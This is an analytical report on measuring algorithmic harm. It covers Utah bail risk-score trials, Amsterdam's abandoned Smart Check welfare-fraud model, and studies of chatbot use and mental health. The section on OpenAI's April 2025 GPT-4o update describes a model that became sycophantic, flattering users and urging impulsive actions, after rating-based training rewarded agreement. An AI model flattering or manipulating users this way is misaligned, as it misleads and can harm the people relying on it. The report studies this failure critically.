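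Seeing the PSA had little overall effect on the judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. In a later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Imai and colleagues found that providing PSA scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions to impose cash bail, and that following the algorithm alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. This counts against Slobogin's proposal to make scores binding, though the evidence comes from a single county. The trial may also understate the effect of providing scores, because the same judges handled cases with and without them, and a judge who sees scores in half of her cases may start to think differently about the others.

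A larger trial in four Utah counties gave a different result. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), partly funded by Arnold Ventures, analysed 9,855 first arrests there. The trial randomly assigned whether the judge saw each defendant's PSA. Utah judges decided on pretrial detention from paper files, without a hearing, so the score was a larger part of their information.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
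|---|---|---|
| PSA favoured release without bail, and judge agreed | 13.3% of cases | 18.0% |
| PSA favoured release without bail, but judge did not grant it | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA opposed release without bail, but judge granted it | 5.0% | 5.6% |

When the tool favoured release without bail, judges who had not seen its score granted such release in 20% of cases, and judges who had seen it did so in 28%. The score influenced judges, but those who saw it still went against it in nearly three-quarters of these cases. Across all cases, the rate of release without bail was 18.3% when judges did not see the score and 23.6% when they did.

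Imai and colleagues also report how many people in each group were arrested for a new crime within two years. Combining their figures gives about 16.2% where judges had not seen the score and 17.1% where they had, a difference that could be due to chance. So the Utah judges demanded bail from fewer people without a detectable rise in crime, although a rise of one or two percentage points is possible.

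### Why an accurate score may change little

An AUC measures how well a score ranks defendants by risk. A judge who has read the criminal record may already rank them in much the same way, so even a score with a high AUC may add little. She may also distrust the score, or agree with it but still fear bad publicity over a release. If she follows it, the result depends on local rules for turning scores into recommendations and on whether the defendant can pay bail. The same PSA, with the same accuracy, could therefore greatly reduce the jail population in one county and have no effect in another.

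Even if a court always followed the risk score, it would not know how much bail would change a defendant's behavior, because the score only predicts what he will do if released without bail. Suppose one man has a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without bail and a 38% chance if he has to pay it, while bail would cut another man's chance from 20% to 5%. The score ranks the first man as more dangerous, but bail would prevent far more crime by the second. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into those who would not offend either way, those who would offend either way, those whom bail would stop from offending, and those whom bail would cause to offend. A court cannot use the risk score to distinguish the second group from the third, because defendants in both would offend if released without bail.

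They propose replacing risk scores with "triage scores", which would compare the likely results of each possible decision, weighted by how good or bad those results are. They have not built one for any court. Building one would require someone to put a value on each outcome, including jailing a person who would have stayed out of trouble.

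## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: consultation, bias tests and a live pilot

Amsterdam was developing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city already had an advisory council for welfare recipients, so it could consult the people its risk score would affect, whereas Stevenson and Mayson had to ask survey respondents to imagine themselves in jail. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop developing the model. Instead, the city dropped some of the variables the council had criticised, tested the model for bias, corrected it and tried it on real applicants in 2023. It abandoned the model when new biases appeared.

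The details are public because the city responded unusually fully to a public records request. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, published the story in June 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The full text is in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and most of the test results come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Data protection law barred the city from releasing individual records, so Lighthouse designed tests that city staff ran. The staff could not exactly reproduce some of the city's earlier results, but the overall pattern was the same.

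The city had good reason to be careful. In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of people claiming childcare benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) examines a 2020 court ruling that SyRI, another government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights.

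### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can refer the application to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator.

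Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share of them finding a real problem. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and said that up to 125 people would avoid debt collection because errors would be caught before they led to debts. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, describes three human checks after Smart Check flags an application. One enforcement employee would decide whether the application needed investigation, another would investigate, and someone in a different department would make the final decision.

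The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered the score. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model's 15 inputs included previous benefits, assets, income and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can indirectly reveal ethnicity. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56.

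The test counted applicants as wrongly flagged if the model selected them but city staff judged that their applications did not need investigating. The city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective. If staff were quicker to find fault with one group, they would confirm more of the flags in that group, and the test would undercount how many of its members were wrongly flagged.

The city compared groups by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, a measure Lighthouse calls the false positive share. The model was fair by this standard if, for example, it wrongly flagged 15 of every 100 Dutch applicants and 15 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants. The city chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

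### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

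The city also measured the errors of its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite biases and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for cases that had not merited investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and traits that were more common among non-Western applicants.

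The correction nearly eliminated the nationality gap on the test applications. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The city did not try to correct the bias against men, which remained.

| Who screened | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
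| Original model, 2022 test | Non-Dutch (30% more) | Men (14% more) |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women (22% more) |

### Why no model could satisfy every fairness measure

The city's measure was one of several it could have used. Lighthouse gives these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
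| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures. The last measure showed a disadvantage for Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

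These measures conflict because the groups differ in how many applications needed investigation, at least according to the city's labels. Call that proportion *p*. Let *r* be the chance that the model flags someone who needed no investigation, and let *F* be the city's measure, the wrongly flagged share of the whole group. Then

*F* = (1 − *p*)*r*.

The figures above imply that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had met its own standard exactly, with *F* at 15% for both groups, *r* would have been 15/53, or 28%, for Dutch applicants and 15/40, or about 37%, for non-Dutch ones. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch would still have been more likely to be investigated.

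The remaining measures are connected in a similar way. If *d* is the share of flags that are mistaken, the share of the group that the model flags is

*F*/*d* = (1 − *p*)*r*/*d*.

If *r* and *d* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the model must flag the groups at different rates. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But no model that still produces false alarms can close all the gaps as long as *p* differs.

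Choosing a measure therefore means choosing whose concern to prioritize. An honest applicant has most reason to care about *r*, her own chance of a needless investigation. The city's measure better reflects the total burden on her group, and *d* matters most to an investigator deciding how seriously to take a flag.

Correcting for nationality also had side effects. The gap in *d* between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that difference too. A spokesperson later confirmed that the city had not checked for bias against parents.

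### The live pilot

The city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications between April and August 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that caseworkers had over-flagged.

Accounts of the model's overall performance differ. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research website, reports that it appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false alarms. Lighthouse found that the number of investigations mostly went up, while the likelihood of finding an application that deserved investigation barely changed. The pilot was poorly designed to settle this because the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two methods on the same applications.

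Lighthouse suspects that the cut-off was too low, and the training data make this plausible. More than half of the past cases in the data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If exactly half of the training cases had merited investigation but only 7% of new applications did, and the two sets were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9% that an application merited investigation. By the cut-off rule for cardiac arrest calls, investigating at a probability of 56% implies that a needless investigation is slightly worse than a missed case, while investigating at 9% implies that a missed case is about ten times worse than a needless investigation. The latter is hard to reconcile with the city's aim of sparing people needless investigations.

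Raising the cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations. The reversal in bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. In a hypothetical pilot with 800 men and 800 women, if the model wrongly flagged 120 men, a 22% higher rate among women would mean 146 wrongly flagged women. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

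This makes it hard to prove that a model is fair. With the same invented error rate, the city would have needed about 8,700 applications to be reasonably sure that the difference between men and women was under 10%, even if there was no difference. That is more than five times the size of the pilot. Checking smaller groups, such as migrant women, would require even more applications.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Council members endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000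 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### What the advisers and welfare recipients said

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte approved the project. But the city says it consulted the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, whose scientific director, Sennay Ghebreab, warned that a model trained on past investigations would inherit their biases.

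Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, was more critical. He argued that reweighting for migration background would not guarantee fair treatment of, for example, women with a migration background, and that such biases would be hard to detect. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project. In his view, the model risked automating unequal treatment, and the city had not shown that the model was necessary or useful enough to justify that risk.

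The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop Smart Check. It thought that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

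In response, the city reduced the number of variables, removing age and others that might introduce bias. According to Open Research Amsterdam, it also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But the city continued with the model, and the council ended its involvement.

The city could address some of these objections by improving the model. If age makes the score discriminatory, designers can remove it, and if the model over-flags migrants, they can reweight the data. Other objections would apply even if the model had correctly picked out the 3%, because it would still have scored the other 97% using data about their homes and finances. The council was asking whether the city should be doing that. De Zwart likewise questioned whether a government should use people's past behaviour to judge their future behaviour, and whether it should use AI on such a vulnerable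 group at all.

Proportionality depends partly on benefits, so accuracy matters to it, because a more accurate model prevents more debts and needless home visits. The city and the council also seem to have had different problems in mind, since the 3% referred to fraud, while Smart Check also looked for mistakes, which are presumably more common. Better evidence on how many debts the model would prevent might therefore have persuaded some members, but it would not have addressed the objection that profiling welfare applicants is wrong in itself.

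Other benefit recipients have similar doubts. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on a study in which measures such as a right of appeal increased recipients' trust only slightly and did not change their fundamental rejection of AI in welfare decisions.

### Did the process work?

One view is that the process worked. The city set conditions, tested the model on a limited number of people and stopped when the model did not meet the conditions. De Koning had described the approach as seeing "if it was going to work", without assuming that it must. Stopping within months is an achievement compared with the childcare benefits scandal, in which false accusations continued for years.

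The opposite view is that the city should have stopped in March 2022, when the people it proposed to score said no. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the possibility of discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed the pilot. On this view, the city spent another year and a half learning what it had already been told, and the applicants in the pilot bore the risk.

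The timing partly supports this criticism. Two months before the first bias test, the council advised the city to stop, so it could not have been reacting to poor results. When the results improved, the team took this as permission to continue. Nothing in the city's account suggests that it would have abandoned a successful pilot because the council objected to profiling. The process could detect a bad model, but it never required anyone to decide whether even a good one was acceptable.

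Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member of Amsterdam's elected council, said councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, after years of development, and that they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote. She thought the technical procedures had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the model meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. As of June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

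This is a strong objection to the idea that ending the pilot solved the problem. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said her group had always said so. But the objection is a weaker argument for Smart Check, because the pilot never showed that the model was fairer than the caseworkers. The city also had options besides Smart Check and the existing process. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied, and IJmker and a colleague thought the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. The city could also have sent a random sample of applications to investigators, which would have shown how often caseworkers were wrong about each group without using a model to select anyone.

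### How much power did consultation carry?

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder with eight rungs, ranked by how much power people have over the result. The lowest two (manipulation and therapy) manage people while appearing to involve them. She grouped the next three (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism, because officials can still ignore what they hear. The top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give people a real share in the decision.

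The Participation Council was around the level of placation, where people may advise but officials decide which advice to follow. Its objections changed the variables in the model. Its main advice was not to build Smart Check, but it could influence only how the city built it. The elected councillors, who had the authority to decide whether to build it, were for a long time nearer the level of informing.

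The sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 of "participation-washing", in which organisations use participation to make a machine learning project look legitimate without giving participants real power over it. Amsterdam is open to some of this criticism. Open Research Amsterdam lists Smart Check among its examples of citizen participation and credits the council with "valuable input", although the council's advice was to stop the project. The same website does state this plainly in its account of the project. The city also accepted at least one unwelcome finding when it ended the pilot.

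A higher rung would not necessarily have been fairer. By the end of 2024 about 35,000 people in Amsterdam received welfare, and a council of 15 could not speak for all of them. Other residents pay for the system too. These are reasons not to give such a body an automatic veto, but they do not justify leaving the decision to the department that built the model. A reasonable compromise would be to require the elected council to vote publicly whenever a body representing those affected objects to a project's purpose. The vote would have to come before development, because a team that has spent years on a project is likely to find reasons to continue.

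Amsterdam has since written Open Research Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, which tell project teams to explain from the start what role citizens will have and what will happen to their input. The guidelines also acknowledge that some decisions will go against that input. Residents who know this in advance can at least decide whether taking part is worth their time. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

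### Fundamental rights assessments under the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act will require some organisations, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, to assess a high-risk AI system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement would probably cover a system like Smart Check, because the Act lists evaluating people's eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use.

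According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the official text of the provision, the organisation must describe:

- how it will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee it
- what will happen if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

It must send the results to the national market surveillance authority and update the assessment if circumstances change.

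Article 27 does not require the organisation to consult the people affected. The Act's preamble says only that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) has a section on participation, but it is expert advice for researchers and has no legal force.

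The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law adopted that year postponed the rules for this category of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published in November 2026, invites comments until 15 January 2027 on the questionnaire that organisations will have to complete.

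Article 27 of the EU AI Act might have changed little in Amsterdam. Before the pilot, the city had carried out a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment, planned human checks and published a description of the model. Article 27 would have made some of this compulsory and required the city to report it to an outside authority. It would not have required the city to consult the Participation Council, or to stop when the council objected.

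## Chatbots and mental health: measuring rare harm among very many users

Amsterdam's pilot covered too few people to show whether the model was biased. A company with a popular chatbot has plenty of users to study, but the harms that matter most may be very rare. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If it seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, 5,000 people would be harmed. But a researcher who followed 10,000 users would have about a 90% chance of seeing no cases.

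Known cases of harm are hard to interpret because someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night may already have been lonely or ill, and might have come to harm anyway.

### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

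A change in training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that adding these ratings, along with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

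OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the model's sycophancy. Automated tests of its behaviour generally gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

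The user test inferred what was good for people from what they chose, which is a kind of revealed preference. But a thumbs-up records how an answer felt at the time, and the harm from bad advice may come weeks later or fall on somebody else. A larger test of the same kind would have given a more precise measure of users' immediate reactions, which were the wrong thing to measure.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good, and to add an opt-in trial phase. Like staged releases in medicine, this phase should catch common faults but will probably miss rare ones.

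### A month of assigned conversations

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already run a randomised trial on effects that develop more slowly, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a professional-sounding voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

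Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Because no group went without a chatbot, something else, such as the season or a holiday, could explain both changes.

The comparisons between groups are more informative. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, although these advantages faded with heavier use. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. The result for voice may be too favourable, because comparing people at equal usage leaves out any harm that voice did by keeping them talking. Voice led people to talk for longer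 (about 6 minutes a day, against 4 for text), and longer use was associated with worse outcomes.

People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. This does not show that heavy use caused the difference, because the researchers assigned the kind of chatbot but let people choose how long to use it beyond a minimum. People who socialised less at the start also tended to use it more. The adjustment helps with that, but it cannot account for what happens during the month. If a man's relationship ends in the second week, he may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and his data will look the same as if the chatbot had made him lonely.

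### What the conversation logs added

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined the trial with an analysis of more than 3 million real conversations. Automated classifiers checked the conversations for signs such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name, so no human had to read them. The researchers also compared very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users, and received 4,076 survey responses from the two groups.

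Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. But the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. The trial was poorly suited to studying this small group because its participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day and had to follow instructions. The logs did not record how lonely users were or how much they saw their friends, and the researchers could not use them to test what would have happened with a different chatbot.

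The two methods were most useful together. In an earlier sample of ordinary use, most signs of emotional involvement were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, it found no clear evidence that voice made them emotionally involved. Phang and colleagues concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. A company with only the logs might have redesigned voice mode to fix a problem that voice mode had not caused.

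### Two weeks without AI

The 2025 trial had no group without a chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came close to creating one by paying 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of common assistants. This trial made a better comparison than the 2025 one, although it was smaller and shorter.

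The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. If loneliness follows a bell curve, that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended, among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Emotional state and wider well-being did not change significantly.

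Most participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help during the break instead. So a chatbot might increase loneliness even among people who don't treat it as a friend, because it answers questions they would otherwise ask other people.

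Heavy daily users did not benefit more from the break than lighter users did. This counts against the idea that loneliness rises steadily with minutes of use, although people who had been using ChatGPT for longer did benefit more. The trial has weaknesses. Everyone knew how long they had to abstain, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

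Other studies link chatbot use to both less and more loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot. On four of the seven days, they were also significantly less lonely than a control group. This is compatible with the findings of Zhao and colleagues, since a chat can make someone less lonely for an evening and still replace a call to a friend. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, a page published by an app company, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. More use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. If both are true, loneliness may be both a cause and an effect of heavy use.

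### Counting people in crisis

None of these trials could measure psychosis or suicide, which are too rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how common worrying conversations are in the company's own traffic. The company wrote detailed definitions of these conversations, reviewed the definitions with outside mental health experts, and used automated systems to look for matches. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) gives the number of weekly users at the time as more than 800 million, so OpenAI's percentages can be converted into numbers of people.

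| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding the numbers would count some people more than once. The numbers also cover people who showed signs of trouble, whatever the cause, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some of these people may have been getting useful help.

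At these rates, a random sample of 981 users would contain an average of 0.7 people with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about half of samples that size would contain none. Even a trial ten times as large as the 2025 trial would have included only about seven.

More than 170 clinicians contributed to OpenAI's work by writing ideal answers, advising on the approach and rating responses. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's responses and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. This agreement rate doesn't measure how accurately OpenAI counted the users in the table.

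### How a small error distorts a rare count

The accuracy of the count depends mainly on false alarms, because nearly everyone the classifier examines shows no signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that 560,000 of 800 million users do show signs, and that the classifier finds 90% of them. The table shows what it would report at different hypothetical false alarm rates.

| Other users wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of all users flagged |
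|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 504,000 | 80,000 | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 504,000 | 799,000 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 504,000 | 7,994,000 | 1.06% |

A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy users would more than double the apparent size of the problem, and one that wrongly flags 1% would make it look 15 times as large. Missed cases matter much less here, since missing one in ten would lower the count by only a tenth.

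Researchers can correct the count if they know two things about the classifier. Precision is the share of flagged users who really belong in the category, and recall is the share of such users that the classifier flags. Then

true share = flagged share × precision / recall.

In the middle row, precision is 504,000 out of 1,303,000, or 39%, and recall is 90%. The formula gives 0.163% × 0.387 / 0.9, which is 0.07% again.

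Clinicians can estimate precision by reading a random sample of flagged conversations. Recall is much harder to estimate because it requires finding the people the classifier missed. In this example, it missed 56,000 people among nearly 799 million unflagged users, so a clinician would have to check about 14,000 users to find one. Reading that many private conversations would also be a serious intrusion.

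OpenAI's post reports neither precision nor recall for its estimates. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that detecting enough true cases means tolerating some false alarms, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. It also warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. Readers can reasonably conclude that many users are in serious distress, but not that the number is 560,000 rather than 300,000 or a million.

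Classifier errors can also make heavy use appear linked to distress even if there is no connection. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, someone who sends 10 messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each week, and someone who sends 100 has about a 1% chance. Phang and colleagues noted this bias for long conversations and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it.

### Reddit posts and a survey of young people

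Outsiders cannot search ChatGPT's logs, but they can read what its users post in public. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used software to group 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about the product by theme. The posts were written between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about emotional attachment rose from 0.6% of the total in January 2023 to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% to 3.0% by the end of the period. Both shares began to climb soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

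The researchers then tested whether anybody could have noticed this at the time. They ran their monitoring method on the old posts in order, and it raised an alert on 29 October 2024, six months before the flattering update led to wide public discussion of GPT-4o's behaviour. The alert concerned therapy posts, not attachment, and a few newspapers were already writing about chatbot therapy that autumn. The researchers also chose which theme to monitor after they knew it had grown, whereas in 2024 they would have had to pick it from many others. One version of the method, based only on posts from the first months, never raised an alert.

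The posts can reveal something nobody had thought to test for, and roughly when it began, but they cannot show how common attachment is because people choose whether to post. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints in the first week involved emotional attachment or support, although companionship and social or emotional issues accounted for only about 2% of ChatGPT messages. This gap is some evidence of how much these uses matter to people, as Dai and colleagues suggest, but people are also more likely to post when they are upset, which would produce such a gap anyway.

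A survey can reach people who never post online. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

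The survey was cross-sectional, meaning it questioned people at one point in time. It can show how common companion use is among the kind of people who answer online surveys, and that lonelier people do more of it. Gallup's researchers acknowledged that it cannot show whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. It also does not measure serious harm. The share who had used AI as a companion is about 200 times OpenAI's estimate for heightened attachment, mainly because "used as a companion" covers much milder behaviour. Anyone setting a limit would have to decide which of the two to count.

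### Acceptable compared with what?

If the alternative is no chatbot, the relevant figure is the harm the chatbot adds minus the harm it prevents. The count of 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning does not measure this, because the chatbot may talk some of them out of it. A trial could measure it in principle, but to detect a 20% rise in an event that normally happens to 1 person in 10,000, researchers would need about 4.3 million people in each group and would have to persuade one group to give up AI.

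If a chatbot prevented 300 suicides a year and caused 100, it would pass a cost-benefit test, but the risk might still be unacceptable because the deaths would fall on different people from those who were saved. HSE's objection to relying on total benefits applies here too, especially if the company could have prevented some of the 100 deaths.

A comparison with a human helpline would be easier to carry out. Trained volunteers and a chatbot could reply to the same messages, and clinicians could rate the replies without knowing which were the chatbot's. But if the clinicians disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time, as OpenAI's clinicians did, they could hardly show that a chatbot gave a bad response in fewer than 1% of cases. The comparison would also be relevant only to people who would otherwise have called a helpline. For someone who would have told nobody, a chatbot that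 is worse than a volunteer might still be better than nothing, or it might make them less likely to seek help.

The most useful comparison is probably with a better-designed chatbot, because a company can act on it directly. HSE's ALARP condition, that operators keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, is based on the same comparison. OpenAI estimated that an October 2025 update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its own standards in mental health conversations. If so, the earlier rate was higher than necessary once the improvement was available.

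A percentage reduction does not show how many bad responses remain. OpenAI did not publish the real rate, but if, hypothetically, 2% of the 1.2 million users with suicidal signs got a bad response each week, a 65% cut would reduce the number from 24,000 to 8,400. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that error rates on its new mental health and emotional reliance tests do not represent ordinary traffic, because OpenAI built those tests around cases the models handled badly.

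A better design also needs a sensible cut-off for intervening. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was and let through content it should have blocked. The right cut-off depends on the intervention. Showing a helpline number to a novelist who is writing about suicide does very little harm. If missing a real case is 999 times as bad as showing the number unnecessarily, then under the rule for cardiac arrest calls, the chatbot should show it whenever the probability of real danger is above 0.1%. Sending the police to someone's home can do much more harm, so it needs a higher cut-off. One classifier may therefore need several cut-offs. Clinicians and people who have been suicidal are better placed than engineers to judge the harms of intervening and of failing to intervene.

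### Rules without a number

OpenAI's October 2025 post sets no maximum rate for any of these harms. The company instead added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. It chose the definitions and the tests, and it decides what result is good enough.

Two American state laws also require procedures. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a similar protocol. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Neither law, as passed, limits how often a chatbot may fail.

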